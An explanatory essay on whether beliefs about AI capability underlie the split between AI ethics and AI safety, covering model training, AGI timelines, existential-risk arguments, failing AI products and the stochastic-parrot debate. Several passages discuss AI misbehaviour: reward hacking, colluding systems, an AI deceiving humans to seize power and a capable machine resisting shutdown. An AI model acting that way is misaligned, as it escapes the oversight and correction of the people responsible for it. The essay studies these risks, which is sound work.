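# Disagreements over AI capabilities and progress as a root of the split between AI ethics and AI safety

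## The two research communities and the beliefs about AI that divide them

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can harm people. Researchers in AI ethics work mainly on the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and unaccountable corporate power. Researchers in AI safety work mainly on preventing severe harm from highly capable systems, including a loss of human control over them. The two communities rank the risks of AI differently, and their dispute intensified in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models. One common explanation for the split is that the communities disagree about what AI systems can do and how fast those systems are improving.

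AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the 1,775 papers from those conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Facial recognition, racial disparity and lack of recourse came up almost only in the ethics papers. Lack of recourse is a typical concern of the field. For example, a program may reject someone's loan application, and the applicant can neither learn why nor appeal.

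AI safety has different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human survival, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned such worries into a technical agenda. The agenda included reward hacking, in which a system collects the points its designers award without doing the job the points were meant to measure. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, has heavily influenced the field. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble part of their safety collection from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They found some concerns almost only there, including AI systems that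 improve themselves and AI systems that collude with one another.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places his own work mainly on the safety side, calls the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis (*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024). Both fields study why models are hard to interpret, how benchmarks mislead and what governance is missing. Many people work in both. Roytburg and Miller used lists of ethics and safety keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had written on themes from both lists. This measure is generous, since a single keyword from the other list makes an author "mixed". Collaboration looks much more separate, with 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joining authors in the same category.

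Open argument between the fields is rarer still. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper in their collection engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Much of the argument takes place elsewhere, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists social media, conferences, the press and public wagers between opposing researchers. This is probably one reason the same slogan so often stands for quite different claims about AI.

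### How a language model learns, and how it becomes an agent

Most of the disputed claims concern large language models. These are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network produces gibberish.

In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Developers first cut an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program computes an error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction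 that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. The model picks up any grammar or geography at this stage because doing so lowered the error, as nobody writes in the rules or facts.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed by good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report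 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, improvements during 2025 came increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair summary of pre-training but not of what follows.

To make an agent, developers surround the model with ordinary software called scaffolding. This software gives the model a goal in plain language and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a place to store notes and a window for running code. Suppose the goal is to repair a faulty program. The model writes a command to run the program, and the scaffolding executes it and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then writes a correction and a command to run the program again. These steps repeat until the program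 works or somebody stops the process. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, so whether an AI system is an agent depends partly on what people have built around the model.

### Five beliefs about capability

A capability belief is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. People on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate five of these beliefs.

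The most philosophical of these beliefs concern understanding, or whether a language model grasps what its sentences mean or strings together probable forms without reference to meaning, as the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrot" has it. Beliefs about present performance concern how well systems do particular jobs today, regardless of how they do them. On scale, some researchers expect that larger models, trained on more data with more computation, will become generally able, while others expect them to get better only at the kinds of thing they already do. Timelines are beliefs about the year by which AI will reach some stated level. Beliefs about agency concern whether systems choose and pursue courses of action or remain tools of whoever runs them.

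Different evidence bears on each belief. A test score is fairly direct evidence of performance but provides very little evidence of agency. A smooth curve of falling prediction error supports a claim about scale, but predicting a date from it also requires guessing how much money companies will keep spending and how much hardware they will keep buying.

A person can easily hold one of these beliefs and reject another. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. A mathematician can accept that result and still deny that the systems understand mathematics, because the score measures what they achieved and not how they did it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" intelligence, which thinks as well as people do, from "human-like" intelligence, which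 thinks by comparable processes, and neither implies the other.

Confusing claims about what a model understands with claims about what it can do distorts how each camp sees its opponents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the label "AI capability deniers", which some people apply to AI ethics researchers, as an oversimplification. A linguist can say that a model understands nothing and still accept that it can write malware. To conclude that it can't, she needs a further premise, roughly that a system without understanding will fail on problems unlike those in its training data. That premise can be tested in a way that claims about understanding may not be.

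### Artificial general intelligence and its definitions

AI timelines are usually forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is broadly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. Surveys of AI researchers often use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, or the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

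The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. The same survey could therefore be cited as evidence that AGI is a couple of decades away or nearly a century away. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which Sarma and colleagues note can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

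There is also no neutral party to settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and adds that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition "calibrated to their own roadmaps and risk narratives". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, while other commentators deny that anyone will ever build it. People who hold these opposing views might still agree about everything a current model does.

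At least some of the disputants can agree on a definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) was co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of catastrophic risk, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, among others. But a shared definition would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

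### Why "near-term" and "long-term" became poor labels

For years writers distinguished the two communities by time frame, with AI ethics dealing with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. These labels were tolerable while nearly everyone expected the decisive advances to be far away. Häggström recalls that even in 2020 and 2021 estimates tended to put them decades away; the most respected analysis of the time, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of about thirty years. By mid-2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the labels because it is confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

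The label "near-term" is also a poor fit. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that discrimination and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so they are not especially near-term problems. They also object that calling one group "long-term" and the other "near-term" makes the first sound farsighted and the second myopic.

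The labels are also biased. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) described one faction as worried about "far-future risks that sound like science fiction", which assumes that the risks are not near. The phrase also suggests that safety researchers care more about distant generations than about the living. Some do argue that way, under the name of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future, and on the vast number of people who may live in it, matter greatly to what we should do now. Häggström used to make that argument in public but has grown less keen on it. He reasons that if AI may kill people within years, there is no need to appeal to the interests of their descendants. For someone with his timelines, AI safety is about the present generation, and an ethics researcher who thinks he is talking about the distant future has misunderstood him, partly because of the vocabulary.

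### The hypothesis and its rivals

Bristow and colleagues tentatively suggest that one root difference between the communities is how likely they think out-of-control AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that continued development will eventually produce autonomous agents that people cannot control. Ethics researchers generally consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues derive several other disagreements from this one, over urgency, money, what regulation would be proportionate, and whether the people who voice the fear do so in good faith.

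The likelihood of losing control also depends on an AI's goals, however capable it is. Häggström's version of the argument for existential risk has a part about capabilities (a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power is possible, and could arrive fairly soon) and a part about motivation (unless developers take care, its goals may conflict with human welfare). Someone can accept the first part and reject the second. The hypothesis here is therefore narrower than the one Bristow and colleagues propose. It holds that different beliefs about understanding, performance, scale, timelines and agency are a root of the split, meaning that they precede the two communities' priorities and help produce them. If it is right, researchers who revise their view of what AI can do should generally revise their ranking of its risks as well.

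*Why They Disagree* (2025) offers the hypothesis some indirect support. It analyzes step by step a debate on AI risk in which both sides considered human extinction unacceptable and mostly agreed about current facts, but disagreed about whether AI would develop gradually enough for engineers to keep it under control. However, the debate was between an optimist and a pessimist about advanced AI, and neither represented AI ethics. One rival explanation is that the communities hold different values, with safety researchers tending to count everyone's interests equally and ethics researchers tending to put the worst-off first. Another, held by Schneier and Sanders, is that the split is a political contest over power and accountability. A third is that the split follows social ties, because each group learned which problems to take seriously from its own disciplines, funders and colleagues.

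## How a belief about what AI can do becomes a ranking of its risks

The AI ethics and AI safety communities each have an argument that leads from a claim about how well AI works to a set of priorities. Such arguments should exist if beliefs about capability help produce those priorities.

### The safety argument: machines that surpass people

Häggström's argument for existential risk has two premises about capabilities and one about motivation. The premises are that a machine able to outthink humanity and seize power is possible (1a), that it could arrive fairly soon (1b), and that its goals may conflict with human welfare unless developers make them match human values (2).

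The alignment problem is the problem of ensuring this match. If developers keep building more capable systems without solving it, they risk creating a system both able and inclined to take control from humans. The problem is urgent because of premise (1b) and because, in Häggström's judgement in 2024, nobody had a convincing plan for solving it.

In support of (1a), Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error. It would be odd if that process had reached the highest intelligence possible, and engineers can copy from the brain. His argument assumes that thinking is a form of information processing, which a computer could in principle carry out. Some object that a language model only produces text and cannot affect the physical world. Häggström replies that it could persuade or deceive humans into acting for it.

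Premise (1b) depends on timelines. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calls it much more open to reasonable debate than (1a).

The main support for (2) is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The standard example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, however absurd that seems to us. Häggström adds that only a tiny fraction of possible goals give any priority to human welfare, and that a capable machine would probably resist being switched off whatever its goal.

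### The ethics argument: products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, start from the opposite claim. Their argument also breaks down into three premises:

- (a) AI systems in use often do not work.
- (b) Companies, public bodies and even critics of AI tend to assume that they do.
- (c) Because of this assumption, institutions act on faulty results and nobody checks them, which harms people.

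It follows that inflated claims about AI themselves cause harm, including claims from people who warn against AI, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Raji and colleagues call such warnings "criti-hype", a term they take from the historian Lee Vinsel. They want regulators to ask first whether a product works at all. If it doesn't, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and existing consumer protection law may apply.

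"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported cases of AI failure from 2012 to 2021 into four groups. Some systems are given impossible tasks. Nobody can infer criminality from a face, because facial features have no plausible connection with it. Predictions of where crimes will happen also can't be made properly, because there are no accurate records of where crimes have happened. Engineering failures come from bad design, careless implementation or missing safety features. Failures after deployment occur when conditions change, when someone attacks the system, or when people use it in ways its designers did not foresee. In communication failures, a seller claims abilities that the product lacks, or sells it for a purpose it cannot reliably serve.

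One case of bad design concerns English tests for foreign students in the United Kingdom. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for someone else. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, lacked the expertise to validate these results but began cancelling the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the invalid tests, ETS wrongly rejected between about 340 and 10,000 of them.

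In another case, the state of Idaho built a formula in 2011 to limit the assistance that people with developmental and intellectual disabilities received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Some of them suddenly lost much of their support. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated the limits, officials said it was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data. Even the officials who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. The formula could do this damage without being sophisticated because officials deferred to it.

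### Harm from failure and harm from competence

Harm from failure occurs because a system does not do what people trusted it to do, as with the cancelled visas. An AI takeover would be harm from competence, which occurs because a system succeeds at something dangerous or unwanted.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) draw almost the same distinction in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They point out that fearing a takeover means fearing AI's competence, whereas the concerns of AI ethics can be about either competence or failure. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks may foster addiction by doing exactly what its designers wanted. Face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person when it fails, but it can also help a government track down its critics when it works. So AI ethics does not depend on the belief that AI is weak, although the argument of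 Raji and colleagues depends on something close to it.

Someone who thinks AI is not very capable will expect it to fail at many of the tasks institutions give it, and will doubt that it could do anything as difficult as seizing power. Raji and colleagues make this connection when they call the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature" and remark that if the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

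A person with a high estimate of what AI can do will tend to see today's failures as temporary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets aside harm from an AI system's mistakes for roughly this reason. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems make fewer of them, and many people are already working to make systems more capable. It also treats severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misaligned goals.

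These two outlooks can lead to opposite judgements of the same research. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop language models from making things up. A researcher worried about misinformation has good reason to welcome this work, but one worried about AI takeover may object to it unless it comes with other safeguards, because it makes models more competent and perhaps better at deceiving their overseers.

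However, better systems do not necessarily cause less harm from failure, because people also trust them with more. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and organizations respond by using it for a hundred times as many decisions. The total number of failures then rises tenfold. People who rate AI as highly capable therefore pay less attention to harm from failure, even though that harm may not have shrunk.

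### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and only show how a ranking of risks responds to a belief about capability. Let the harm that AI does at present be 1 unit, and let a catastrophe be 1,000 units. Let *q* be the chance that AI becomes capable of causing the catastrophe within the period we care about. Finally, suppose that if AI does become that capable, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The expected harm from catastrophe is then

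1,000 × 0.1 × *q* = 100*q*.

This equals the present harm when *q* is 1 percent, so catastrophe ranks first only when *q* is higher than that. The last column of the table shows the results if the chance of catastrophe given the capability is 0.001 instead.

| Chance of the capability (*q*) | Expected harm if the later chance is 0.1 | Expected harm if the later chance is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
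| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 |

With the original numbers, someone who puts *q* at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent both rank catastrophe first, despite their large disagreement about capability. A sceptic must put *q* below 1 percent to rank present harm first on grounds of capability alone, which is a much stronger claim than saying the technology is overhyped.

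With the lower figure of 0.001, the expected harm from catastrophe is *q*. Since *q* is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the expected harm from catastrophe can at most equal present harm. Two people could agree that vastly superhuman machines will certainly arrive and still rank the risks differently, because one thinks the machines will probably be easy to control. In Häggström's terms, *q* corresponds to premises (1a) and (1b), and the second probability depends largely on premise (2).

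Values can have the same effect. If the probability stays at 0.1 but someone counts present harm as 200 units because it falls mainly on people who are already badly off, present harm always comes first, since the catastrophic term never exceeds 100. This is a problem for Jha and colleagues' argument that, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who give priority to other problems must consider a takeover implausible. Those researchers might instead give more weight to present injustice, or think that nobody can do much useful work on takeover yet. Changing a belief about what AI can do therefore reverses the ranking only if the other inputs allow it.

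The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that numerical estimates of existential risk from AI make speculation look more precise than it is. This is a good reason not to base policy on a figure like 0.1. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, which means ranking it against other risks.

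Häggström considers a model whose release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which gives an expected death toll of 8,000. He takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. This worry is much weaker at the 1 percent threshold in the invented example, where the overall chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

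### Objections to the premise about alien goals

Premise (2) is probably the weakest part of the safety argument, and Häggström concedes that it is "not literally proven". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine would need general intelligence to take over the world, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. In their view, a generally intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong.

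Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument against Müller and Cannon. His main reply is that their objection confuses facts with values, since a machine with other values need not share our view that killing people is wrong, however intelligent it is. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a superintelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that it probably would. Few possible goals favour humans, but that does not settle the question either, because developers do not pick goals at random. Evidence about trained systems is more useful, and by 2025 Häggström was also citing experiments in which models behaved in seriously misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

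By contrast, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. The experiments tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Models were given the same questions at least 30 times, and their error was divided into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. On the paper's measure of "error-incoherence", a model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although this last trend was noisy.

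Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a hostile goal. If so, some of the harm that safety researchers expect from competence would come from failure instead. But error-incoherence measures only the share of errors that are inconsistent, and a more capable model can make far fewer errors overall. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, consistent error could come to dominate as its abilities improve. Premise (2) is about that situation, so their results weaken it but do not refute it.

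A different objection is that even if superintelligent AI had hostile goals, people would have many chances to stop it. They could refuse to build it, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and doubt that most of these measures would work. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably acquire resources without their willing help. Refusing to build it is more promising, but many safety researchers already call for something similar, as they did in the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

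### Objections to the premise that AI often does not work

The evidence of Raji and colleagues doesn't measure how often AI fails, so it leaves the "often" in premise (a) largely unsupported. They started with a database of more than 800 reported incidents and controversies, and kept the 283 cases in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm. Products that worked without incident would never have entered the database. The cases do show that failures are varied and can be severe, which is enough to refute the assumption that regulators can take functionality for granted.

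The cases are also old, with the latest dating from 2021. Someone who expects failures to disappear as models become more capable could accept every case and still consider the problem temporary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence against that view in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one for general assistants. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. The models became substantially more accurate over that period, but their reliability improved only slightly, and an agent that could complete a task often failed on another attempt.

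The newest models broke rules much less often in the customer service tasks, and their confidence matched their results better. The two sets of tasks also cover only a small part of what agents do. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues make a convincing case that reliability matters more as people hand over control. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working alone.

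Greater capability also helps little with some of the tasks that Raji and colleagues call impossible. Predictive policing, for example, would still rely on distorted records, because a better model cannot recover data on crimes that nobody reported.

Raji and colleagues overreach when they dismiss the fear of losing control as premature. Their cases concern products that companies and governments had already put to use, including some quite simple formulas, whereas Häggström's argument concerns the most capable machines anyone may build. The market can be full of faulty products while a few laboratories make rapid progress, so a person can consistently accept both premises (a) and (1b).

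## Whether language models understand: the octopus test and the stochastic parrot

The best-known argument that language models do not understand language comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won an award at the main conference in their field. Bender and Koller were criticizing the habit, in both academic papers and the press, of describing models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 as understanding language.

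### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Intents often concern the physical world, as when someone asks you to open a window, but can also concern abstract things such as bank accounts.

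Expressions also have conventional meanings, which stay the same from one use to the next, but a listener often needs more than these. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

With these definitions in place, the argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
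2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They use "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict text, so their conclusion covers base models and leaves open what later training might add.

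### The octopus test

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

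At first A may notice nothing, because she and B mostly exchange small talk and the octopus can produce the sort of thing B used to say. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope. But it may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

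Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires connecting the words to real objects and reasoning about what those objects can do. The octopus cannot do this, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 in the role of the octopus. In one attempt it told the person to punch the bear and run to the store.

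The story supports two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is that the octopus does not know what "coconut" refers to, since it could not pick one out from a pile of objects. The other is that A will eventually notice the deception. Bender and Koller hold both, and write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They reason that people constantly say new things, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. A sceptic needs this premise to get from "the model understands nothing" to "the model will fail".

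Two smaller thought experiments make the same point about training data. In one, a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen the output of any program, is asked to run one. In the other, a model trained on large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing connecting the two, is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are "ridiculous" and unfair, but their point is that the unfairness comes from training data that lack the information the task requires.

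### What the 2021 paper meant by a stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the harms of building ever larger models. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and it applies because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. "Parrot" suggests repetition without comprehension, though a model can fit the definition without copying whole passages, by combining familiar pieces in new ways.

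Just before this definition, the paper denies that a language model's text rests on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the paper, finds the denial about the reader the hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to fit what their models write to an imagined reader.

People use "stochastic parrot" to make at least three claims. The first is that a model's words have no connection to the things they are about. The second is a prediction about performance. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". In a 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared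 it to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The third is a warning that readers tend to see meaning and intent in any fluent text, whether or not anyone put them there.

Someone can accept the warning and reject the prediction, or the other way round. The evidence on each is also very different.

### Does meaning have to lie outside language?

The first premise is a definition of meaning, and there are others. One tradition in linguistics holds that a word's meaning consists at least partly in the pattern of contexts in which people use it. On that view, a language model learns some meaning almost by definition, because it learns those patterns. Bender and Koller reply that "use" should mean people's use of words to convey something to each other, not the distribution of words in a collection of text.

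Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, presses the objection with words that have little to do with the senses. Nobody learns group theory, a branch of mathematics, by touching a symmetry, and very few people learn what *habeas corpus* means by being detained. This is a good objection to the view that every concept needs a sensory experience behind it, but Bender and Koller do not hold that view, as the example of bank accounts shows. A law student who learns *habeas corpus* from a book already knows what prisons and judges are.

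Gyges makes a more serious charge, that the argument is circular because it defines meaning as something outside text and then concludes that a model trained on text cannot learn it. This isn't quite right, because a learner can find out about one thing from evidence of another. Astronomers, for example, learn what stars are made of from light alone. The definition therefore does not settle whether a model can work out meaning from text, and the argument depends on its third premise to show that it cannot.

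### Do models still learn only from form?

The second premise was true of GPT-2 but is false of current models. Gyges points out that developers have trained every major frontier model since GPT-4 on images or other non-textual data as well as text. To train a model on captioned pictures, developers convert patches of each picture into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with the caption's tokens. The network can then use what is in the picture to predict the caption more accurately. The model with the unlabelled dog photographs lacked this connection between pictures and words.

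Reinforcement learning also connects a model to something outside the text when the model's score depends, for example, on whether a program passes its tests or proof-checking software accepts a proof.

Bender and Koller anticipated both cases. They allowed that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and that the tests included with Java programs on GitHub could give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding". By their paper's standard, then, current models have access to some meaning. But they added that a model can learn meaning only so far as the data represent what people intend to communicate. A passed test shows what a program does, which is close to its whole meaning, but reveals much less about what a worried patient wants when asking about a symptom. Human ratings of answers contain some information about that, since people presumably prefer answers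 that address what they meant.

Salvaggio defends the description of language models as stochastic parrots on different grounds. He argues that a model becomes more useful if it can look up whether a train has left the station, but it still receives that information as text. So does a passenger who reads the departure board, although the passenger has seen trains. His argument is also less convincing for photographs, which models do not receive as text.

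None of this refutes the 2020 argument, which was not about systems trained in these ways, but people cannot simply apply its conclusion to a current chatbot. The magazine essay *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) in The Argument makes this complaint. Its author has used base models, accepts that "stochastic parrot" was coined for them, and considers them nothing like today's products.

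### How much of the world a model can recover from text

The third premise is the most interesting, because researchers can test it. The case against it starts from the fact that people write about a shared world, and facts about that world affect which words they put together. A model that keeps track of those facts should predict the next word better than one that doesn't, so training may push it to work them out. Gyges imagines a much cleverer octopus that lives for a million years and reads every text message ever sent, and says it would apparently understand the language. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text makes no difference. The thought experiment can't settle the disagreement, because each side relies on its own intuitions about what the octopus would understand.

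Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran something close to a real octopus test in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and no description of the board or of discs changing colour.

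After the model was trained on millions of randomly generated games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers ruled out simple memorization by training another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board inside the model using a probe, a small separate network that learns to read a particular fact from the activity of a larger one. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent when the same method was applied to an untrained model. They then altered the model's internal activity so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This last step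 matters most because it shows that the model was using its record of the board to choose moves.

A powerful probe might compute the board position instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by finding that a much simpler probe succeeds if it distinguishes "my discs" from "the opponent's discs" instead of black from white.

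Othello is an unusually favourable case because it is a tiny world with fixed rules, and a list of moves completely determines the position. Ordinary text leaves out a great deal and contains many falsehoods. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) therefore studied Llama 2, a family of models from Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave the models place names and trained simple probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes worked fairly well on places they had not seen in training. This is weaker evidence than the Othello experiment, since information can be present in a model without having much effect on what it writes.

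Gyges relies on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper in which Huh and colleagues found that as models get larger, those that learn from text and those that learn from images organize things more similarly. If a text model treats two things as alike, an image model is more likely to do so as well. Gyges takes this as proof that the parrot description is false. That is too strong, because the similarity was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the trend is hard to explain if text models learn only surface patterns.

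Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found evidence on the other side in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions was full of streets that do not exist, and the models did much worse when detours forced them off the expected route. On similar tests, an Othello model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did poorly. So a model can learn either an accurate picture of the world behind its data or a patchwork that fails in unusual situations, and its ordinary test scores may not show which it has learned.

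Together, the experiments show that Bender and Koller state their third premise too strongly. They argue that meaning cannot, in principle, be learned from form, but form sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct a hidden state of affairs. But the model recovers only structure. Othello-GPT could not distinguish a board with black and white discs from a field with sheep and goats that obeyed the same rules. Likewise, an octopus could learn how coconuts relate to palms, ropes and catapults and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

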